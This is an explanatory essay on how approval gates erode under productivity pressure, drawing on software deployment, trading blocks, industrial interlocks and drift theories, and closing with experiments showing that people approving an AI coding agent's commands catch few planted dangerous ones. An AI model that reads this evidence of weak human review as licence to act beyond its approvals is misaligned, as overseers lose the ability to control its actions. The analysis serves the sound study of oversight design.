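# How manual approval steps weaken under productivity pressure: evidence from software, trading and industrial automation, and what it implies for AI autonomy

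## What an approval gate is and how it can weaken

An approval gate is a point in a process where work stops until a person, or something acting for a person, permits it to continue. Software companies, banks, factories and hospitals put gates at steps where a mistake would be damaging or hard to undo. Every gate also delays work, and the delay grows when the work leading up to it speeds up. People have responded by removing gates, loosening them, bypassing them, handing them to computers, or pressing "approve" without looking. Programmers, traders and machine operators have decades of experience with this problem, which now affects AI systems too, many of which stop at set points to get a person's permission to act.

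### Three gates

A programmer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague must review and approve before anyone merges it into the main copy. This review is meant to catch errors and to enforce what auditors call segregation of duties, the rule that someone other than the author must approve a change, so that no one person controls the whole process. According to DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, organisations have traditionally met that rule by requiring approval from a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee outside the development team that approves changes to live systems.

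When a trader at a bank enters an order to sell shares, the order system compares the order's size with a limit. An order above the limit triggers either a hard block or a soft block, depending on how the bank has built the system. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main bank regulators, defines both in its *Final Notice* (2024) to Citigroup's London trading firm. A hard block stops the order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block is a warning that the trader can dismiss. On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered a basket worth $444 billion. The system raised 711 alerts in a single pop-up window, 646 of them soft, and the trader overrode the soft ones. A hard block on the order's total value would have stopped the whole basket, but Citigroup had one only on its New York desk and not in London.

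The third gate is the interlock, a mechanical device that prevents a machine from running while a guard is open or a condition is unsafe. A hydraulic press can crush a hand, so manufacturers fit a guard with a switch, and the press cannot operate unless the guard is closed, according to the training firm OSHAcademy. *General Requirements*, guidance from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, requires the same arrangement for revolving barrels and drums. An engineer decides beforehand what "safe to run" means, and nobody gives permission at the moment of use. This makes an interlock a kind of hard block, although a worker can defeat it by taping the switch down.

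A kill switch immediately halts an automated system and cancels its pending actions. People often discuss it together with approval gates, but it differs from them because it works after someone has given permission, or where nobody asked for any. Facebook's *Rapid release at massive scale* describes a similar control, an emergency stop button that keeps a faulty release from spreading further.

### Five forms of erosion

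A gate erodes when it checks or catches less over time, whether or not the written rule has changed. Erosion takes five main forms. The examples here are invented.

The simplest way to weaken an approval gate is to remove it. For example, a hospital pharmacy might require a second pharmacist to countersign every repeat prescription, until the manager drops the requirement during a short-staffed winter.

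An approval gate can stay in place but weaken because its threshold rises. For example, a company might require a finance officer to approve every purchase above $500, then raise the limit to $5,000 because requests are piling up. The officer reviews each request as carefully as before but now sees only a small part of the spending.

People can also bypass an approval gate without changing it. For example, a bank might hold any payment above £10,000 for a second signature. A clerk with a £30,000 invoice and an angry supplier on the phone could avoid the check by sending four payments of £7,500.

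Rubber-stamping, or approving without examining, leaves the rule, the threshold and the route unchanged. For example, a plant supervisor who signs forty maintenance permits each morning used to walk out and look at the valves first, but now signs the whole stack at a desk. Habituation, a weakening response to a signal that is repeated without consequence, can lead to this. *Habituation to pain*, a review, takes the standard scientific definition from Rankin and colleagues (2009), in which the response weakens because of the repetition itself and not because the senses or muscles are tired.

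Finally, an organisation can automate the gate. For example, an insurer might let a program approve small payouts that a claims officer used to approve. This is still an approval gate, because the program acts for a person. Automation alone doesn't show that the gate has eroded, since the program may catch more bad claims than the officer did. The gate has eroded only if the program checks less or catches less.

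These changes leave different traces. Removing the gate or changing its threshold usually leaves a dated rule change. Routing work around the gate shows up when someone compares the gate's log with a log of what happened. An approval given without reading the request leaves the same record as a careful one: a name, a time and the word "approved".

### Decisions and drift

Someone decided to drop the pharmacist's countersignature and could say when and why, but the supervisor stopped looking at valves without anyone deciding on it. The organisational theorist Scott Snook, who studied how US fighter jets came to shoot down two US helicopters over Iraq in 1994, wrote of "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". This is usually called *practical drift*. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an overview of the idea, distinguishes it from a plan to change a system by small steps,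 because drift is a by-product of people adapting to their work. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes how a small departure from the rule goes well and becomes the new norm, which makes the next departure only a small step too. People inside the organisation don't see a violation, because everyone is following local practice.

Drift does not always make things worse. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, cited in the same overview, argues that it is normally a drift to success, as people learn to handle situations the rule's writers did not foresee. People can also make a decision without thinking the matter through.

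When people deliberately decide to loosen a gate, others can examine that decision. Meta, which owns Facebook, runs a system called RADAR that reviews and merges low-risk code changes without a human reviewer. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model scores every change for risk, and only changes below a threshold qualify. Meta deliberately relaxed that threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile, so that the safest half of changes could qualify instead of only the safest quarter. This loosened the gate, but it may also be calibrated trust, which means checking less because the thing checked has been shown to be more reliable.

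Telling calibrated trust from erosion takes evidence of reliability from outside the gate. At Meta, one class of AI-written changes comes from "runbooks", preset instructions from which an AI tool produces one type of change each. A runbook's changes can skip human review only after it has gone 60 days with no production incidents, few reverts (changes that engineers undo after merging) and few rejections by human reviewers. Incidents and reverts are fairly independent of the reviewer, but rejections come from the gate itself and would also fall if reviewers stopped reading the changes.

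### Why the approval rate cannot show erosion

The approval rate is the share of all items that the gate lets through. It is the easiest figure to get because it can be calculated from any log of decisions. The catch rate is the share of truly bad items that the gate stops. The two rates can change almost independently.

Suppose 1,000 requests arrive and 10 of them are bad. A careful reviewer stops 9 of the bad requests and approves the other 991 requests, or 99.1%. A careless reviewer stops 1 and approves 999, or 99.9%. Their approval rates differ by only 0.8 percentage points, but the careless reviewer catches 10% of the bad requests instead of 90%, and lets nine through instead of one.

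The general relation is short. Let *p* be the share of requests that are bad, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the share of good requests that the reviewer wrongly stops. Then:

approval rate = 1 − *pc* − (1 − *p*)*f*

When *p* is 1%, a fall in the catch rate from 100% to zero raises the approval rate by only one percentage point. A change in the share of good requests wrongly stopped has 99 times as much effect, because good requests outnumber bad ones 99 to 1. If a reviewer who used to send back 2% of good requests over wording stops doing so, the approval rate rises by about two points, even though the reviewer misses no more bad requests than before. The approval rate also depends on the quality of the requests. If only 1 request in 1,000 is bad and a careful reviewer stops it, the approval rate is 99.9%, the same as the careless reviewer's. So a high approval rate does not show that a gate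 is weak, and a rising one could mean that requests have improved, that reviewers have become less fussy or that nobody is reading the requests.

Four other measurements do better, mostly in combination.

- **Catch rate.** Measuring it means knowing which items were bad, either because they caused trouble later or because someone planted them. It also takes a lot of bad items. Nine stopped out of ten is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from roughly 60% to 98%. And it means little without the share of items stopped, since a gate that stops everything has a perfect catch rate. Meta's engineers tune their risk score on the pair: their example is flagging 10% of changes to catch 60% of those that cause incidents, where flagging a random 10% would catch about 10%.
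- **Coverage**, the share of items that reach the gate at all. If half of all requests go round a gate with a 90% catch rate, and half the bad ones go with them, the organisation stops only 45% of its bad requests.
- **Effort per item**, such as minutes spent, files opened or comments written. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from a web-hosting company, counts approvals that came with no comment and approvals that took under five minutes. Effort is a proxy. A reviewer can read a good change closely and have nothing to add.
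- **Later harm**: reverts, outages, losses, injuries. This is what the gate is for, but it arrives late, and it depends on how bad the incoming items were and on whatever safeguards lie further down the line.

Organisations often measure approval processes in ways that would not show that a reviewer had stopped reading. For example, DORA suggests tracking the share of changes that need manual approval and the time changes spend waiting for it, both of which help find delays. DORA also recommends tracking the change fail rate, which measures later harm.

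### How software releases lost their manual sign-off

Much of the best-recorded evidence comes from software, where the final human approval has been disappearing for almost two decades. Shahin, Babar and Zhu (2017), in *Continuous Integration, Delivery and Deployment*, distinguish three practices whose names are easily confused. In continuous integration, programmers merge their work often, perhaps several times a day, and automated tests run on the result. Continuous delivery keeps the program ready for release, but a person still makes the final decision to release it. Continuous deployment differs only in removing that approval gate, so a change that passes the tests goes to customers.

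An early and much-discussed case was IMVU, a company with a 3D online product. Timothy Fitz, an engineer there, described its process in a 2009 post that Eric Ries quoted in Startup Lessons Learned's *Continuous deployment and continuous learning* (2009). When a programmer committed a change, all the tests ran, which took nine minutes. If they passed, the code was deployed, which took another six. IMVU did this about fifty times a day. Fitz argued that leaving finished code in a queue caused defects, because its surroundings changed while it waited and its author forgot how it worked. Fitz also thought that more manual testing would not keep up with the program's complexity, but conceded that no amount of automated testing ensures that a feature survives use by real users.

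Instagram's engineers gradually reduced the approval step in their software releases before removing it. They used to release a change to one machine, read that machine's logs, and then release it to the rest. They scripted this routine, with a prompt asking whether to continue, then added automatic tests and error thresholds, and later had the script select which change to release. By that stage a person usually only had to answer "yes" a couple of times per release, so the engineers automated the answers too. At first they ran the fully automated version only while they were at their desks watching. Human approval probably added little by the time they removed it, because the tests and thresholds already did the checking.

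Facebook made a similar change. Its release engineers had pushed out website code three times a day, with a larger release each week. By 2016 more than 1,000 changes were arriving daily, a weekly release could contain 10,000, and the company judged the manual effort unsustainable. Over the year to April 2017 it moved to releasing code every few hours, first to employees, then to 2% of production, then to everyone. Many other organisations kept the manual step. In the survey behind *An Empirical Study of Architecting for Continuous Delivery and Deployment* (2018), about 55% of respondents said their software was ready for release at least once a day, but only 37% said they deployed automatically that often.

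Auto-merge applies earlier in the process, when a reviewed change joins the main copy of the code. This setting merges a change once preset conditions are met, without a person pressing the button. *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available* (2021), an announcement from GitHub, the site where many teams keep their code, presented it as a way to stop waiting for slow tests just to click "merge". The conditions can still include human review, and GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* explains that the merge happens only after all required reviews and checks pass. Auto-merge by itself therefore removes a click, and oversight depends on whether the conditions still require a person's approval.

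By 2026 some companies had stopped requiring human approval for some code changes. At Meta and Vercel, and on a smaller scale at Intercom (*AI is approving our pull requests*), an AI reviewer approves changes that the company's rules class as low-risk, and people review the others. Tiered autonomy extends this idea to everything an AI system does by sorting its actions into levels, each with its own requirement for human approval. For example, a coding assistant might read files freely, edit them after one general permission, and ask every time before deleting a database.

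### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show whether a gate should weaken or strengthen under stated assumptions, but not how much any real gate has changed. Experiments come closest to establishing cause, because the researcher plants the bad items, knows the catch rate and can vary one thing at a time, but volunteers in a short session may behave differently from employees who have done the same task for years. Operational records cover real work in large numbers, but they seldom show what the gate missed, and several things usually change at once; Adams and colleagues say that their safety figures after the threshold was relaxed are not a causal estimate. Surveys can cover behaviour that leaves no log, such as taping down an interlock, but the results depend on who answers and what they will admit. Official investigators can obtain internal documents to reconstruct in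 detail how one firm's gate failed, though they rarely look at firms where nothing went wrong. Accident reports are useful for tracing a sequence of events but give little evidence of how common its ingredients are. Dekker points out that departures from procedure may be just as common before safe outcomes as before accidents, so finding them before an accident does not establish that they caused it.

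## Theory: why more throughput weakens a manual check

The simplest reason a manual check weakens when work speeds up is that the reviewer runs out of time, as queueing theory (the mathematics of waiting lines) explains. Another is the effort that checking takes. Safety researchers who studied accidents and control rooms have also described slower processes, in which people's standards or skills change without anyone choosing it. All of these can affect the same check. But people may also check less because less checking is needed, and it is hard to tell which explanation applies.

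### Waiting time near full capacity

Imagine one reviewer who takes requests in the order they arrive. Requests come in at random moments, and some take longer to review than others. In the standard single-server model, with Poisson arrivals and exponentially distributed review times, the average time from submitting a request to getting an answer is:

time in system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity here means the number of reviews the reviewer could finish in a day without a pause. With a capacity of 10 a day and 5 arrivals a day, a request takes 0.2 days, half of it waiting and half in review. With 9.5 arrivals a day, it takes 2 days, 1.9 of them waiting. The delay is ten times as long, though arrivals have not quite doubled, because the reviewer has less slack. At 5 arrivals a day the reviewer is free half the time and can absorb a sudden bunch of requests, while at 9.5 the backlog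 from one busy morning can last for days.

At 10 or more arrivals a day, the average delay grows without limit. If 12 requests arrive each working day, the backlog grows by about two a day and reaches roughly 100 after 50 working days.

Real queues differ from this model. If every review took exactly the same time, the delay at 9.5 arrivals would be about 1.05 days instead of 2. People also react to a long queue by submitting less, or by bundling several changes into one request, which makes each review longer. These factors change the length of the delay, but it still climbs steeply as arrivals approach capacity.

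Unless an organisation adds reviewers, reviews must get shorter or some requests must skip review. If the team insists on answers within 0.2 days, capacity has to stay 5 requests a day above arrivals. In an eight-hour day, a capacity of 10 allows 48 minutes per review. At 20 arrivals a day, the reviewer needs a capacity of 25, or about 19 minutes per review, and at 50 arrivals, less than 9 minutes. To keep both the 48-minute review and the short delay, the reviewer can take only 5 requests a day, which at 20 arrivals means a coverage of 25%.

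If this is the main reason a gate weakens, effort per item should fall when the queue is long and recover in a quiet week. We can't tell from the formula how much the shorter reviews miss. Reviewers who spend 19 minutes instead of 48 will miss few additional faults if most turn up in the first ten minutes, but they will miss the serious ones if those take half an hour to find.

### When a check pays for itself

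A check is worth its cost when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an item is bad, *d* the catch rate, *L* the loss that a catch avoids and *c* the cost of checking one item. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is bad, a bad one costs $50,000, and a check costs $5. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the bad requests saves $6.80 per request on average, so the check pays. One who catches 5% saves $2.50, and the company loses $2.50 every time it checks. (The two catch rates come from the experiments covered in the next section.) The break-even point is a catch rate of 10%.

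Once reviewers start to skim and catch less, a manager has a good financial case for dropping the review, and the case gets stronger the more they skim. The same numbers also justify improving the review. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it is worth $1.80 more per request than it costs, so a company could spend anything under $1.80 per request to raise the rate from 5% to 13.6% and still do better than with no review.

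Queues raise *c*, the cost of the check, because delay also costs money. Suppose the $5 consists of $3 for the reviewer's time and $2 for a delay of 0.2 days, at $10 a day. If the delay grows to 2 days, the cost of the check rises to $23 and the break-even catch rate to 46%. A check that was clearly worth having may now look like waste, even though the reviewer is as careful as before.

The calculation is unreliable because nobody knows its inputs well. *L* is an average, and a few enormous losses can dominate it. With an average loss of $5 million, the same $5 check would be worth its cost at a catch rate of 0.1%, but a firm that has never had such a loss will probably leave it out. *p* can mislead as well, since authors may take more care when they know someone will look. *c* and *L* also often fall on different people. A reviewer with forty requests waiting loses time to each careful reading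 straight away, while a missed fault may affect another team months later.

### Rasmussen's migration towards the boundary

The cost rule describes a decision that someone could write down, but in most accounts of organisational drift nobody makes that decision, at least not about the system as a whole. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gave the best-known model of how this drift happens. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, began by designing control systems for hazardous plants and found that accident records kept leading back to people and their managers.

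Rasmussen's model treats a job as a space with three edges. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, and the workload is more than people will accept beyond the second. The third is the boundary of acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident. People have a lot of freedom inside the space because no written procedure covers every circumstance. They try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random "Brownian movements" of gas molecules. These variations add up in one direction because people find the ways that take less effort and managers push towards the ways that cost less. Both pressures move work away from the first two edges and towards the third.

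Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The chart of causes includes equipment a shipyard had added to the ship's load, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, berths in two harbours, time pressure from operations managers and the crew's working patterns. Separate departments had made sensible local savings, and none could see the combined effect on the ship's stability.

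An approval gate is usually one defence among several. Rasmussen argued that such layered defences are likely to degenerate when cost pressure dominates, because breaching one of them has no immediate visible effect. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are bad, and every request must pass a reviewer and then an automated test. If each check independently catches 90% of bad requests, an average of 0.1 get through. If the reviewer's catch rate falls to 10%, the average rises to 0.9. The risk is nine times as high, but the team can still expect less than one incident per 1,000 requests, and may take the lack of incidents as proof that skimming is safe.

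Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. He argued that people tend to use up any extra safety margin, and that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary visible to the people working near it and let them practise coping there. At an approval gate, that might mean showing reviewers which bad requests they had let through.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned the idea into a computer simulation, and the simulated organisation drifted as Rasmussen had described. This shows that the assumptions produce the drift, but not whether real organisations fit those assumptions.

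### Normalization of deviance

In Rasmussen's model people depart from procedure, but the sociologist Diane Vaughan described a gate that weakened while everyone followed the rules. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan had been looking for a case of organisational rule-breaking and thought she had found one in the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing seven people. Records in the National Archives contradicted this. Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, wrote that NASA's managers had kept to every launch decision rule, both in the years before the accident and on the night before the launch.

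The fault lay in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers had expected no damage to them. When a flight came back with damage, they analysed it and judged it acceptable, reasoning that a second ring would hold if the first failed. Vaughan considers this first acceptance the critical one because it became the precedent for later risk assessments. Each later step was small and looked routine. Vaughan calls this process *normalization of deviance*, in which people examine evidence that something is not performing as predicted and officially reclassify the deviation as normal.

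The warnings were also harder to interpret at the time than they seem now. Some were mixed, since several clean flights might follow a damaged one. Others were weak, such as the damage after three freezing nights in January 1985. It was the worst up to then, but the engineers had no proof that cold was the cause and did not expect such weather again. By mid-1985 the rings were eroding on every flight, which made erosion routine. The engineers had predicted it, so they took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

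Production pressure affected all of this without anyone having to give an order. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a service that would largely pay for itself through frequent flights. After the fourth flight, NASA's leaders declared the shuttle "operational", and engineers could no longer interrupt the schedule for tests as long as their data showed that the boosters were safe to fly. Every launch required processing 60 million components and thousands of countdown activities, and people worked evenings and weekends to finish the paperwork.

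On the eve of the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F. Their charts were inconsistent, because some of the data suggested that the rings would hold at 30°F and some showed problems at 75°F. NASA's managers demanded the same quantitative proof they would have demanded for a recommendation to fly. Four Thiokol managers then reversed the advice, and the shuttle took off at 36°F. The people who wanted to stop the launch had been made to prove their case, although the review was designed to make engineers prove that a flight was safe. In Vaughan's view, the engineers' concern and hunches should have been enough to stop a launch.

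The theory predicts that reviewers at an ordinary approval gate stop treating a known flaw as a reason to refuse once a few items with that flaw have gone through safely. An auditor looking for broken rules would find none. A better test would be to give today's reviewers requests that their predecessors rejected three years ago, without telling them about the rejections, and see how many they approve.

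### Practical drift between groups

Snook's theory of practical drift also covers what happens when several groups drift apart. *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, an article in the safety trade magazine ISHN, describes the theory as a four-stage cycle.

In what Snook calls the "designed" stage, planners assume that whatever one group does will immediately affect the others, so they write strict rules for the worst case. In the "engineered" stage, people follow those rules, although in daily work the groups affect each other less than the planners assumed. In the "applied" stage, people learn shortcuts from workmates, nothing bad happens, and the shortcuts become the real procedure. Each group knows its own habits have changed but assumes the others still follow the rules. In the "failed" stage, a rare event makes the groups depend on each other, and those assumptions turn out to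 be wrong. Managers usually respond with stricter rules, which restarts the cycle. Snook warned that "the tighter the rules, the greater the potential for sizable practical drift".

On this view, a weak check does the most harm when other people still rely on it. A programmer can reasonably test less because a colleague will review the change, and the colleague can reasonably review less, assuming the programmer has tested it.

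Snook's own case is less clear-cut than the theory. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, examines the same shootdown. Orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other allied aircraft entered, but the helicopters went in first. They had an official exception, granted because they made the trip so often, and nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The helicopters also stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters, which the operation's commander testified had been presented as a safety measure. So part of the gap between rule and practice came from decisions that commanders failed to coordinate, rather than from drift.

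The shootdown also involved an approval gate in the strict sense. The lead fighter pilot was supposed to report an unidentified aircraft to a commander aboard the radar plane and wait for permission to fire. According to Leveson and colleagues, the pilot did neither. The task force commander partly blamed haste, because other fighters were about to arrive and might have got the credit.

### The problem of hindsight

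The main objection to all three drift theories is that people apply them after something has gone wrong. Grøtan, in *The Stratified And Dialectical Anatomy Of Organizational Resilience*, grants that practical drift and normalization of deviance are powerful metaphors for explaining failure, but finds them very difficult to spot in action. Similarly, in Vaughan's account, the engineers could see where their decisions were heading only in hindsight. An investigator who knows the outcome can pick out the departures that point towards it. Official inquiries into the shootdown identified more than 130 mistakes, and the published analyses disagree about which ones mattered.

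This objection is serious because if any accident confirms drift, and a safe record only means that the accident hasn't happened yet, then no evidence could count against the theory. Testing it requires measurements that start before anyone knows the outcome. *The natural lifespan of a safety policy* (Maurice, Auroy and Vincent, 2010) reports such measurements from a hospital where a new rule required anaesthetists to record, the day before surgery, which drugs they planned to use. The researchers checked patient records before the rule, just after it, and again at six and twelve months, without telling the staff. Compliance rose at first, to 86% for some items, and then declined. A major trigger was a senior colleague who did not comply. This is good evidence that practice can drift from a rule even when there is no accident to explain. But the rule concerned record-keeping, and the study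 doesn't show whether patients were any less safe.

Vaughan suggests another way to address the problem, which is to use anonymous questionnaires to study how often people break rules in routine work as well as in disasters, and to ask them why.

### Reliable automation and its supervisor

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) concerns what people remain able to do, whereas the drift theories concern what they come to accept. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about operators who monitor automated industrial plants. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, which are usually to check that the automation is working and to take over when it is not.

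Both tasks get harder as the automation gets better. People cannot keep watching closely for something that almost never happens, and making them keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Manual skill and the ability to recall how the plant behaves both fade without practice. Operators who ran the plant by hand used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for its current state, but someone called in suddenly by an alarm has no time to do this. Since an alarm means that something unusual is wrong, the person taking over needs to be more skilled than average. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The early systems relied partly on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would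 not have.

If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is deciding correctly. Bainbridge called such monitoring "an impossible task". The supervisor can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The alternative is to make the computer use methods and a speed that a person can follow, even if that is less efficient.

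An approval gate stops the work until the reviewer answers, so the reviewer, unlike a control-room operator, does not have to notice unprompted that something needs attention. The loss of skill carries over more directly from control rooms to approval gates. If Bainbridge is right, people who used to do the work should catch more errors than newcomers who have only approved it, and their advantage should shrink with the years since they last did it. More hours for reviewing would fix an overloaded queue but would not restore these skills.

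### Calibrated trust as a rival explanation

Less checking can be correct on the calibrated-trust account, unlike the other accounts, and the cost rule shows when. Suppose, as before, that a bad request loses $50,000 and a check costs $5. If 1 request in 100 is bad, checking is worth the cost when the reviewer catches more than 1% of bad requests. If 1 in 1,000 is bad, the reviewer must catch more than 10%. At 1 in 10,000, even a perfect reviewer only breaks even, so a careful organisation should stop checking every request if the rate of bad requests is lower than that.

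Reviewers spend less time and approve more in either case, so telling the explanations apart takes measurements that they predict differently.

| Observation | Calibrated trust | Habituation | Overloaded reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort per item | Falls for sources with a good record and rises again if they fail | Falls as the reviewer sees more requests, risky or safe, and recovers after a break | Falls when the queue is long and recovers when it is short |
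| Catch rate on planted errors | Stays high for risky or unfamiliar requests | Falls across the board, even on requests the reviewer opens | Falls on busy days |
| Later harm per 1,000 approved items | Steady or falling | Rises, unless incoming work has improved | Rises after busy periods |

Effort is the easiest of these to measure, but the average is the least useful measure of it because it doesn't show how reviewers divide their remaining effort between changes. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on a routine change from a proven source and half an hour on a change to the payment system is probably exercising judgement, while spending ten seconds on each would be hard to defend.

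The amount of harm that follows approval can be misleading as the only measure of how well a check works. Suppose 10 in 1,000 requests were once bad and a reviewer caught 90% of them, so one got through. Now only 1 in 1,000 is bad and the reviewer catches 10%, so an average of 0.9 get through. The harm record looks slightly better, although the check has almost stopped working. If the source returns to its old quality, nine bad requests per 1,000 will get through. The reviewer's trust in the source is calibrated only if it can fall as well as rise, and a reviewer who has stopped examining requests no longer collects the evidence that would lower it.

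Planted errors are the most direct test, but precise measurement takes many of them, and they can make reviewers distrust the source. A handful is enough to tell a catch rate of 90% from one of 10%, but reliably telling 13.6% from 5% takes about 175 planted errors in each period. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system, and cited an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators made every decision themselves anyway. An organisation can reduce this distrust by telling reviewers that tests occur and revealing each planted error as soon as they have decided on it. However, reviewers who know about the tests may read more carefully, which would make the measured catch rate higher than the rate without tests.

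## Controlled experiments on whether people catch rare bad requests

Giving each person only one planted bad request can keep them from watching out for such requests. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with 1,053 people, who stopped 13.6% of the planted requests. Psychologists have studied similar tasks since the 1940s, and their experiments help explain why people stopped so few.

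### One dangerous command per session

Claude Code is a programming assistant that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before running a command, and the user approves or refuses. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

The experiment compared human testers with a classifier. A research vendor hired paid testers for a coding study and gave them a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran. The classifier judged the same commands.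 Anthropic reports the totals and the figures for each of the two ways tester and classifier could disagree. The remaining figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89% of the commands. Stopping every command flagged by either the tester or the classifier would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so the human check would have added very little. The two checks also tended to fail on the same commands. Testers caught 13.6% of all the commands, and at that rate they would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed, but they caught only 6. The same features probably made a command hard for both the classifier and people to recognise.

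Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic does not say how many testers were in the late group or whether the timing of the command was random. Even if the session itself caused the whole decline, testers were already missing about 83% of dangerous commands early on, so most of the failure needs another explanation.

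The set-up may partly explain the low catch rate. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wiped it. Someone who knows the environment exists only for a study could reasonably assume that nothing in it can do real harm, and approve commands on that basis. This is the best reason to doubt that developers at work would catch as few as 13.6%. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted commands were blatant. Developers might well catch fewer subtle ones.

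The testers' knowledge of commands also matters, because a tester who can't read a shell command can't tell that it is dangerous. Anthropic describes them as "professional testers" in its text but as "paid developers" in a chart caption quoted in Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The article doesn't report how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the experiment, and a catch rate means little without that figure.

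Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify a new default setting, so it stood to benefit from a wide gap. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, readily accepted that people stop reading prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation of a separate claim, that auto mode defeats malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. Small flaws in the design could not explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the exact human figure is much less certain.

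People can catch more bad requests when they are looking for them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approved or refused an AI agent's commands. Across 40,000 plays, they caught 67% of the threats. This was not a controlled experiment, since the players chose to take part, and the game's author acknowledges that several prompts were ambiguous. One was a request to read a settings file, which is harmless for some programmers but exposes the passwords of others. Still, the catch rate in a game about spotting threats suggests that many of the 910 approvals in Anthropic's study came from people who could have recognised the danger if they had been looking for it.

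### Attention over a long watch

The oldest experiments studied how well people detect rare signals over long periods. During the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why operators on long watches missed signals. Mackworth built a simulated radar display, the clock test, in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped two steps. Volunteers watched for the double jumps for two hours. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also found that an interruption, such as a telephone call, could improve performance again.

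A vigilance decrement would produce the kind of fall that Anthropic saw, but the tasks differ in how long the signal lasts. A double jump in Mackworth's test is over in a moment, and anyone whose mind has drifted misses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the brief signals of vigilance experiments with medical scans, which stay on the screen until the doctor moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so a developer who has been daydreaming can still read it, and a lapse of attention should matter less at an approval gate than at a radar screen. Yet the fall among Anthropic's testers, from 17% to 5%, was proportionally much steeper than Mackworth's, so tiredness from long watching is unlikely to be the whole cause.

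### Why people miss rare things

Search experiments resemble manual approval more closely, because participants can look for as long as they like. In the best-known series, which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues began in 2005, volunteers looked at cluttered pictures and said whether a target was there. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

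Signal detection theory separates two possible reasons for such a change. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell a target from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people wanted more evidence when targets were rare. The criterion moved by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, with no reliable change in sensitivity.

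When bad requests are rare, a reviewer can make fewer mistakes overall by stopping fewer requests, even though more bad ones get through. For example, a reviewer with a fixed sensitivity (*d′* = 2.5, assuming normally distributed evidence) might face 1,000 requests, 10 of them bad. If the reviewer's threshold for stopping a request is low enough to miss only 7% of the bad ones, it also stops 15% of the good ones, giving an average of about 151 false alarms and 0.7 misses. A higher threshold that misses 30% of the bad requests stops only 2.4% of the good ones, giving about 24 false alarms and 3 misses. The higher threshold therefore produces about 27 mistakes instead of 152, and is the better choice unless a miss does more than about 55 times as much harm as a false alarm.

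At many approval gates a miss does cost that much, but the reviewer notices the false alarms more, because they annoy colleagues every day.

Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted further when experimenters told people after every answer whether they had been right than when they gave no feedback. When targets are rare, almost every answer of "nothing there" is correct, so each confirmation strengthens the expectation that nothing is there. Something similar probably happens at a permission prompt, where a developer approves hundreds of commands and sees nothing break. The comparison is imperfect, because a command that leaks a password also appears to work. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect for jobs where people rarely learn how they did.

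Their average is also probably somewhat too high, since the smaller studies reported larger effects, a common sign that journals left weak results unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to use. Even so, the direction of the effect was consistent.

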